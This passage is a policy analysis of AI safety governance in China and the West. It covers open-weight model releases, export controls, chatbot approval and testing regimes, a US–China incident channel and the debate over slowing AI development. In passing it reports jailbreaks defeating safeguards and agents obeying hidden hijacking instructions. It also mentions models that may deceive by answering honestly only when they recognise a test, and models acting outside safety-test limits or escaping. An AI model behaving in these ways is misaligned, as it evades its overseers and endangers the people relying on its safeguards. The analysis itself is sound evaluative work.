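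Openness can also help people defend computer systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI model because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping, according to Axios. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Lawfare notes that a company under attack can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so it does not have to send sensitive data to anyone else.

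Z.AI calls this an "open shield". Axios reports that, by the company's own count, GLM models have found over 2,400 vulnerabilities, more than 1,000 of them serious. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Z.AI also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Moonshot similarly argues that open models let more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

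The third argument is about shared access. If only a few American companies control the best models, they and their government can decide who gets protection. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) discusses how far open models can count as global public goods. Chinese officials have a strong reason to find this argument persuasive because American export controls already restrict China's access to chips.

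The Chinese government also benefits from openness in ways that have little to do with safety. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that open releases help offset China's shortage of computing power and give domestic chipmakers a model to optimise for. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have predicted a forced move to closed models since January 2025, but open releases have continued. These benefits suggest that the government would probably favour open releases even if the safety arguments for them were weaker, though they do not undermine those arguments.

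### The case against

The main objection is that a developer cannot undo an open release. If Z.AI discovers a new danger in a model on its own servers, it can add a filter within hours or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can only release a safer version and hope that people switch. Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Some people will have downloaded it more than once, but Z.AI could not recall even a few thousand separate copies.

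Users can also remove the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that others can retrain a released model to get around its protections, after which neither regulation nor technical safeguards can contain it. Attackers may not need to retrain GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques often defeated its safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but they acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model.

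Supporters of openness can reply that open models are weaker than the best closed ones, so defenders with access to closed models have time to prepare, but that time is getting shorter. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute also warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

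Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open release depends on the danger. In computer security, the same model can find a flaw for the attacker and for the person who repairs it, so wide access has defensive value. In biology, a model might help someone make a pathogen much faster than it could help a country produce and distribute a vaccine. The "open shield" is therefore a reasonable argument for releasing some hacking tools, especially if defenders get them first, but a poor one for releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

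TC260 has become more willing to discuss these trade-offs. The Carnegie Endowment notes that TC260 warned in the second version of its framework that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". TC260 proposed only to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models to the products built on them. The third version criticises both open and closed models. Chinese officials have their own reasons for distrusting closed models, and Chen Yixin's essay lists closed ecosystems among the ways certain countries hold others back.

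*Beyond the Binary* also proposes levels of access rather than a simple choice between open and closed, with full release only when there is credible evidence that developers can effectively reduce the risks. The proposal is sensible, but that evidence is hardest to produce for full release, because a developer would have to show that the model remains safe after other people have modified it in ways nobody has tried yet.

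### Why access controls do not fit an open release

Western scaling policies mostly assume that the developer keeps control of the model. GLM-5.3 is an example of how the lack of that control affects the usual safeguards.

| Safeguard | While Z.AI runs the model | After Z.AI publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who the users are | Can exclude suspicious customers | No effect on people who run their own copy |
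| Filtering requests and answers | Can block an attack in progress | Each operator decides whether to use a filter |
| Monitoring for misuse | Can reveal a pattern and lead to a ban | Z.AI cannot see what people do |
| Training the model to refuse | Works unless someone tricks the model | Works until someone trains it away |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Keeps the model out of attackers' hands | Pointless |
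| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Limits what the model can do | Still limits it, until someone retrains the model |

If GLM-5.3 reached OpenAI's High level for hacking, OpenAI's rule would allow Z.AI to offer the model on its own servers, provided that identity checks, filters and monitoring reduced the risk enough, but not to publish the weights, because those measures would stop working once the weights were public. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so a capability threshold alone cannot determine whether a release is acceptable.

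The mismatch is especially clear in measures against theft. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include measures to keep unauthorised people from obtaining the weights. A developer would have little reason to protect a dangerous model's weights from foreign spies if it planned to publish them online.

Thresholds can still work for open models if the developer applies them before publication and uses the result to decide whether to publish the weights. The gradual release that Z.AI and Concordia AI would allow for a yellow model is a weaker measure. It gives defenders time and may reveal problems early, but attackers eventually get the same model. Gradual release reduces the final risk only if the developer is prepared to stop the release partway.

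### The October 2026 export controls

The Chinese government has proposed rules that could take some of these decisions away from developers. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and MOST published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned or restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. The draft sets very different rules for different ways of sharing AI.

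| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Banned | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; AI that generates and mutates malicious software |
| Restricted | "Important" large models; AI tools that help find security flaws |
| Simpler licensing | Exports of open-source technology; Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad |
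| Not covered | Use through websites, apps and programming interfaces; technology that is already public |

These details come from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and from two Reuters reports, including AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). While they wait for the final rules, companies must register certain transfers of technology abroad.

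The ministry's reasons combine several meanings of *anquan*. It wants to prevent misuse, such as the use of AI-generated malicious software against important systems. It also wants to avoid "losing control over technologies" and their improper spread, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Control here means control by the state rather than by an operator. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted by Global Times, adds the economic reason of preventing others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

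The draft would not apply to GLM-5.3 because its weights are already public. It is less clear how the draft would affect a stronger successor that Z.AI has not yet released. Publishing the model would put it in the public domain, where the controls do not apply, but Z.AI might need permission to publish it. The simpler licensing for open-source exports suggests that officials expect to approve many such releases. It is also unclear whether a general coding model that is excellent at finding flaws would count as a restricted tool for finding them.

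Observers disagree about how much will change. Concordia AI concludes that the controls are "not the end of open weight". CNAS (2026), an American think tank, sees a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. It notes that in July the Ministry of Commerce had already discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, with options that went as far as barring public release. In August, two months before the draft, Cheung and Wang described a compromise in which basic models could be released freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would be limited to domestic use.

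The draft fits that compromise fairly well, and it is the best guide to what the government intends. But a domestic-only model could not be open in the usual sense, because if anyone in China could download the weights, someone would soon send them abroad. The developer would have to restrict access within China as well.

If the government adopts the controls, they will bind developers, which the Alliance's commitments do not. They could also lead Chinese companies to control access more as OpenAI and Anthropic do, since a company could sell the use of a powerful model abroad while keeping its weights. They would not fully replace a safety policy, because the categories depend partly on whose data trained a model and which government systems it serves. A model trained on public data could be very dangerous even if the Chinese state did not consider it especially sensitive.

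## Verification: who checks a safety claim, and how

Z.AI judged for itself when GLM-5.3 was safe enough to publish. Verification requires someone else to check, and the method depends on the claim. A tester can check a model by giving it questions and tasks. Anyone checking a developer must also find out whether the company ran the tests it describes and what it did about bad results. Governments checking one another need evidence about laboratories and data centres that the other side may prefer to hide.

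Passing one kind of check is weak evidence of passing the others. For example, a developer could submit a safe chatbot to a regulator while its own engineers used a much more dangerous model, and a government could inspect its companies honestly while its army trained models in secret.

### How a chatbot gets approved in China

The 2023 regulation on generative AI lets the CAC check a chatbot before the public can use it. The duty covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The process has six main steps:

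1. The company reviews its training data. Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
2. It tests the model's answers. It draws at least 1,000 questions from its question bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.
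4. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
5. Provincial officials review the documents, question the model themselves and pass the case to the CAC in Beijing.
6. If the CAC accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list. An app that uses an already filed model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

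The percentages come from TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), the basis for the national standard that took effect in November 2025. Its 31 risks fall into five groups, which concern core socialist values (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial misconduct (five), the rights of individuals (seven), and accuracy and reliability in sensitive services such as medical advice (two).

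The samples are large enough to catch common faults. A model that gave unacceptable answers 15 per cent of the time would almost certainly fail. But if one prompt in 10,000 led a model to give usable instructions for a weapon, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a prompt. Even if the sample included one, the model could still pass, because the test allows up to 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

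The process also does not require tests of whether a model can hack a network, help make a pathogen or evade its operators. TC260's 2024 document asked developers to pay attention to long-term dangers such as self-replication, but set no pass mark for them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who says that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red teaming and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

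Another limit is that the regulation exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so an unreleased model would not need a filing, however dangerous it was. But the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market until it is satisfied, a power most Western regulators lack. If it added tests for hacking and weapons capabilities to the filing, China would have a mandatory check on some frontier risks without creating a new institution.

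### Tests by CAICT and the industry ministry

CAICT tests for a wider range of dangers than the CAC does, but participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. In 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results.

In July 2025 CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. Ding, who writes ChinAI, had concluded that CAICT's testing had narrowed to hallucination, but corrected himself after finding these results.

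Some of CAICT's other findings are also unflattering to Chinese developers. One domestic reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to elicit it. In a joint test with the technology company Ant Group, CAICT found sensitive material in 6 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In CAICT's early results for 2026, agents that run on a user's own device seldom generated harmful content, but *AI Safety in China #26* reports that many still struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

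However, CAICT keeps most results anonymous. A hospital buying a coding assistant may learn that two of 15 products are high-risk, but not which two. Anonymity probably persuades more companies to take part, and CAICT can still warn them privately. But it removes much of the commercial pressure to improve, since customers don't know which products to avoid.

A second body under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, is building another test. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to help create a safety benchmark. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will test models with many unusual inputs and jailbreaks, under human oversight.

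The benchmark is supposed to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard for generative AI. The two lists are probably similar, so the benchmark would improve testing for familiar problems rather than extend it to weapons or loss of control. The centre says that current frameworks cannot meet complex governance needs and that industry needs a standardised platform. The complaint is fair, but a second benchmark under the same ministry could also let companies choose the test that suits them.

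### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to compare models over time. The first edition covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Because Concordia selects the models, a developer cannot avoid the comparison by declining to register.

The platform uses existing benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score in four domains. Capability tests measure skills such as finding software flaws, while safety tests measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. A risk index combines the two scores, so a model can have a high index because it is very capable, poorly protected or both. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index recorded had risen in every domain over the previous year.

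| Domain | Rise in the highest risk index | Related test result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% | The best score on the CyBench hacking challenges rose from 25 to 40 per cent |
| Biological | 38% | Four models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols |
| Chemical | 17% | Only 30 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of harmful requests |
| Loss of control | 50% | 30 per cent of models scored below 50 out of 100 for honesty |

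These increases are for the riskiest model so far, a measure that cannot fall even if every new model is safer than the last. It is still useful for open-weight models, because an attacker can keep using an old one, but it does not show how the typical model has changed. The cyber, biological and chemical risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early and then declined.

Concordia found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four domains and were the only families that always scored above 80 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. This result is more credible because Concordia is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favour American companies. It also found that reasoning models were much more capable than other models but only about as safe, which is the imbalance that proponents of the AI-45° Law warn against.

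Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. One likely reason is that refusals are easier to train and test. A developer can collect thousands of requests for help with weapons and reward the model for declining them. It is harder to collect examples of a model behaving well in situations that appear unmonitored.

Measures of loss of control are also weaker. In its first report, Concordia used honesty as an early indicator, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but an honest agent can still delete the wrong files, and a deceptive one may answer honestly when it recognises a test. Models could therefore become safer or more dangerous without any change in their honesty scores.

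Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and warned in August that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The risk indices rose severalfold, much more than the 17 to 50 per cent rise in the first report. Models had become more capable, but a new version of a platform can also change the tests or how it combines scores. The index is also not a probability, so a tripled index does not mean a disaster is three times as likely. The warning is a reason for developers and regulators to test the models concerned more closely.

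### American and other foreign tests of Chinese models

The best-known foreign test is *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It compared three DeepSeek models with American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Hijacking: hidden instructions that divert an agent from its task | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as those using leading American models |
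| Jailbreaks: malicious requests with a common trick added | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent, the American models with 8 per cent |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

CAISI's test was a fair measure of DeepSeek's open weights, though not necessarily of DeepSeek's own app. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its service. Many businesses use DeepSeek the same way, and an attacker would not add the filters. One objection is that the comparison with closed American models was uneven, because those models come with whatever protections their developers provide.

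CAISI's independence is also open to question. It is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the Trump administration had asked it to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The CAC checks chatbots for departures from the Party's positions, so the answers it requires could count against a model in CAISI's evaluation.

The findings on jailbreaks are harder to dismiss because Chinese testers found similar weaknesses. CAICT has an interest in the success of Chinese industry, yet it rated most of the coding models it tested as medium or high risk. Concordia's results support the same conclusion. But all these figures are for models from 2025, and DeepSeek has since released much newer ones.

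Foreign testers have since paid more attention to what Chinese models can do, as in the tests of GLM-5.3 by Anthropic's researchers and of Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute. If DeepSeek or Z.AI thinks a foreign tester has treated its model unfairly, another laboratory can download the same weights and run the test again.

### What Western governments require

Western developers still do most of their own safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It credited Anthropic with commitments to outside audits but urged the company to restore its earlier promises about pausing.

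The index shows how much outside reviewers depend on companies' cooperation. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public material and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey. Two are Chinese, one is American and one is French, so the failure to respond was not unique to Chinese companies.

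Government testers can learn more when a developer gives them early access. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute draws on three years of testing frontier models with developers' cooperation. It warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a check just before release is less adequate. But the Institute does not seek to impose requirements, so a developer can decline its advice.

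Several American states have begun to make disclosure compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives government bodies powers to check it. The report also says that California needs a stronger system of evaluation, which suggests that the arrangements for checking companies are less developed than those for trusting them.

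New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above US$500 million to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

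An audit checks different things from a model test. Suppose a company promises to test each new model for hacking ability before its engineers use it. A tester who gets the finished model can measure its hacking ability but cannot tell when the company first tested it. An auditor can find out whether the company kept its promise by comparing the dates in its records and interviewing staff. But a company whose policy sets a very high risk threshold can follow that policy, pass the audit, and still release a dangerous model.

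The EU combines disclosure to a regulator with outside testing. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must report each model's risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office when they bring it to market, and must normally also use independent evaluators. Under the Act, the European Commission can also request information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

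The American federal government has gone further in practice. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls its review of models before release only "nominally" voluntary. According to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, an executive order in June asked developers for access to their top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the review.

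| System | Power before release | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| China's filing | The CAC can refuse a public chatbot | That a service has passed, but little about its results |
| CAICT's tests | None | Mostly anonymous ratings |
| US federal review | Voluntary on paper, strong in practice | Very little |
| California and New York | None | Safety frameworks and some test results |
| Illinois | None | Frameworks, with independent audits from 2028 |
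| EU code of practice | A report to the AI Office, but no approval | Limited, since the full report goes to the regulator |

China's filing process gives a regulator the clearest legal power to stop a product before release, though mainly over its content. The American federal review may be a stronger check on dangerous capabilities, but it depends on officials' discretion, and outsiders cannot judge how well it works. California gives the public the most information but cannot block a release. Combining the power to block a release with public disclosure would be better than either alone. Officials could stop a model but would have to publish their reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

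### Mutual recognition of test results

A company that sells a model in several countries may have to test it several times. Zhou Bowen has called for mutual recognition, which would let one country accept another's test results. The World Internet Conference's expert committee made a similar proposal for cross-border evaluations as part of a framework centred on the UN.

For this to work, laboratories would need not only a shared benchmark but also common rules on reasoning time, tools, number of attempts and whether to remove the model's refusals. Without such rules, a laboratory in Shanghai and another in London could run the same challenges honestly and reach different verdicts, since a model's score can depend heavily on whether it uses extended reasoning, as it did in the Shanghai hacking tests.

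One precedent is the Common Criteria arrangement in computer security, under which about 30 countries accept one another's certificates for products such as smart cards and firewalls. China is not a member, and participants generally recognise certificates only at the lower levels of assurance. Governments are evidently willing to rely on foreign tests for routine products but want to check the most sensitive ones themselves.

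China and Western countries might accept one another's AI test results on hallucination or resistance to common jailbreaks long before they agree on tests for biological weapons, which are more sensitive because the tests themselves can reveal dangerous knowledge. The easier agreement would still be useful, since it would give laboratories practice in reproducing one another's work. It would not help a government detect a model that a developer never submitted for testing.

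### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for their governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xinhua's account of the meeting did not mention the proposal, according to *US-China AI talks* (The News International, 2026).

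Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first within the trade negotiations, but officials from the two countries had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, without a lasting result.

After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while the Chinese version referred to an AI dialogue and said "in November". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on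 crisis communications.

The two governments described the purpose of the dialogue differently. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects. Its foreign ministry had said in September that it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

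It is unclear whether the officials' meeting took place in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The leaders' summit is not proof that officials held their planned technical exchange.

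Bessent also said the leaders had agreed at the summit that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but much harder to verify. An inspector could see an officer at a console without knowing whether the officer makes the decision or merely approves whatever the software recommends.

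The incident channel has a similar problem. Suppose a Chinese power company detects an attack from American servers, and the US government reports that an AI company's model has escaped from a test. Chinese officials would have to decide whether this was true or a cover story for a military operation. A quick warning would help, especially if it arrived before China noticed the attack. But the officials would probably also want the model's activity logs, which could expose the AI company's secrets and weaknesses in its defences.

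The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what happens after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The German Marshall Fund notes that Anthropic found its models had compromised three organisations in July 2026, and that models from Google and Moonshot had also acted outside the intended limits of safety tests that summer. A rule that covered only attacks across the Pacific might exclude most of these incidents, while a rule that covered every escape from a test could produce more alerts than officials could handle.

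Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information. This is sensible because each side could check the other's reports against what it already knew. If the United States reported an incident that a Chinese company had seen independently, China would have some reason to trust the next report. But a few accurate reports would be weak evidence about whether a government was hiding other incidents.

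### What it would take to check a limit on training

An agreement to limit how powerful AI models can be would need much stronger verification. A model's abilities are hard to measure before training ends, so most proposals limit computing power instead. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what they are being used for and whether that use exceeds the limit.

Large training runs are fairly conspicuous. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the amount that California's law uses to define a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, an advanced chip from 2022, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The time needed to reach the limit would be:

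Time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

With 100,000 chips, a developer would reach the limit in about 29 days and draw about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about nine and a half months but draw only 14 megawatts, making it much easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building. With newer chips, both runs would be faster and need less electricity.

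Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what known chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each record came from a permitted run, partly by repeating small pieces of the training. Countries would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

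Inspectors can rely on a small sample of chips. If a country has declared a million chips and 1 per cent of them are being used for a forbidden model, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1 per cent are being used this way, the chance falls to 26 per cent, so inspectors would need a larger sample or repeated visits. They would not find chips the country never declared, even if they examined every chip on the list.

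Several parts of such a system do not yet exist:

- **A shared inventory.** China would have to disclose its domestic chip production and any chips it had obtained despite American controls. The United States tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, so China has good reason to fear that an honest list would help Washington close the gaps.
- **Trusted records on the chips.** The hardware would have to save records that its owner could not alter and that would not reveal a company's model to a rival state. Both countries would have to trust the design, and existing chips might need new software or equipment.
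- **A limit that covers later training.** GLM-5.3 owed its new hacking ability to further training. A rule that counted only the first and largest stage of training would have missed this, as would one that ignored several smaller runs whose results a developer later combined.
- **Inspectors and a way to settle disputes.** Someone would need access to commercial and military data centres, and the two governments would have to agree in advance on what follows if a country refuses entry.

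The missing inventory is probably the greatest obstacle, because better chips and more inspectors cannot make up for undeclared data centres. Satellite images, electricity records and intelligence could help find the largest ones. This evidence is better at detecting a new site with 100,000 chips than at showing that 10,000 chips in an existing building are serving customers instead of training a forbidden model.

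## Slowing AI development: the arguments and the Chinese response

Inspectors could enforce a limit on training only if governments wanted one, and in September 2026 the Chinese and American governments both rejected a proposal to slow AI development. Slowing down is the hardest test of any claim to balance development and safety. Almost everyone supports more safety research, but when that research falls behind, someone has to decide whether development should wait for it.

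### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says one reason is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similarly bad aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

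By "pacing" he doesn't mean halting. Companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
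2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also demanded tighter restrictions on China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. He wanted to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over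 the next 3-5 years".

The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay. The heads of three competing American developers therefore agreed, at least in public, that AI was moving too fast.

### Rejection in Beijing and in Washington

Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan reports that the commerce ministry also attacked the essay, but ABC News links that criticism to an American warning about distillation, so Guo's statement is better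 evidence of the government's position.

The Global Times commentary accepts that rapid progress has created a danger of losing control of AI, and calls this a problem for all humanity. It objects that Amodei wants to hold China back first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards.

President Trump had dismissed the idea the day before Guo spoke, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that he also called fears of extinction a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would cost America its edge over China and that companies could regulate themselves. The White House did accept a part of the plan that does not slow development. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that six companies had signed a White House accord by 13 October,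 and Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Critics in both countries suspected a commercial motive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but weaker reasons to doubt the danger. Liu himself said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

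### The argument that a slowdown would freeze America's lead

American companies are ahead, and the most common Chinese objection to a general slowdown is that China would be agreeing to remain second. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says that when your lead becomes harder to keep, "you want everyone else to slow down". Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes him to support the view that American companies and officials both want to contain China.

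Whether a slowdown preserves a lead depends on its design. Suppose American models score 160 on a capability scale, Chinese models score 100, and both improve by 10 points a month. China is then six months behind. The table shows where both countries would stand a year later under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | American score | Chinese score | Time China would need to close the gap at its own pace |
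|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 280 | 220 | 6 months |
| Both improve at half speed | 220 | 160 | 12 months |
| Only America slows to half speed | 220 | 220 | None |
| America slows to half speed, and chip controls slow China to 2 points a month | 220 | 124 | 48 months |
| Both stop at a ceiling of 200 | 200 | 200 | None |

Real capability does not fit on one scale, but the example shows why the same essay could look like containment in Beijing and like a gift to China in the West (Leavy, 2026, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*). Leavy's worry applies if only America slows down. The Chinese objection applies if both countries slow down equally, and even more if America slows down while restricting China's access to chips, which is close to what Amodei proposed. The Chinese objection does not apply to a common ceiling, which would let the country behind catch up.

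Ma would answer that nobody will respect the ceiling. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he says. China would therefore need to verify that American companies had stopped, and the means to do so don't exist yet. The objection also weakens as the lead shrinks. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. If the gap is that small, China would lose little from a freeze.

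Amodei has a reasonable case for wanting a larger lead, since a country that is further ahead can spend more time on safety before its rival catches up. Xiang Ligang, another Chinese technology commentator, calls it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The two aims are compatible, since governments often negotiate with rivals they are trying to contain, but Amodei is offering China very little. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricts China's access to advanced computing.

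### The argument that being denied technology is a danger

TC260 counts losing access to foreign chips as an *anquan* risk. On that view, a slowdown enforced through chip controls would make China less safe, even if it made the rest of the world safer. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not put at risk, and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms.

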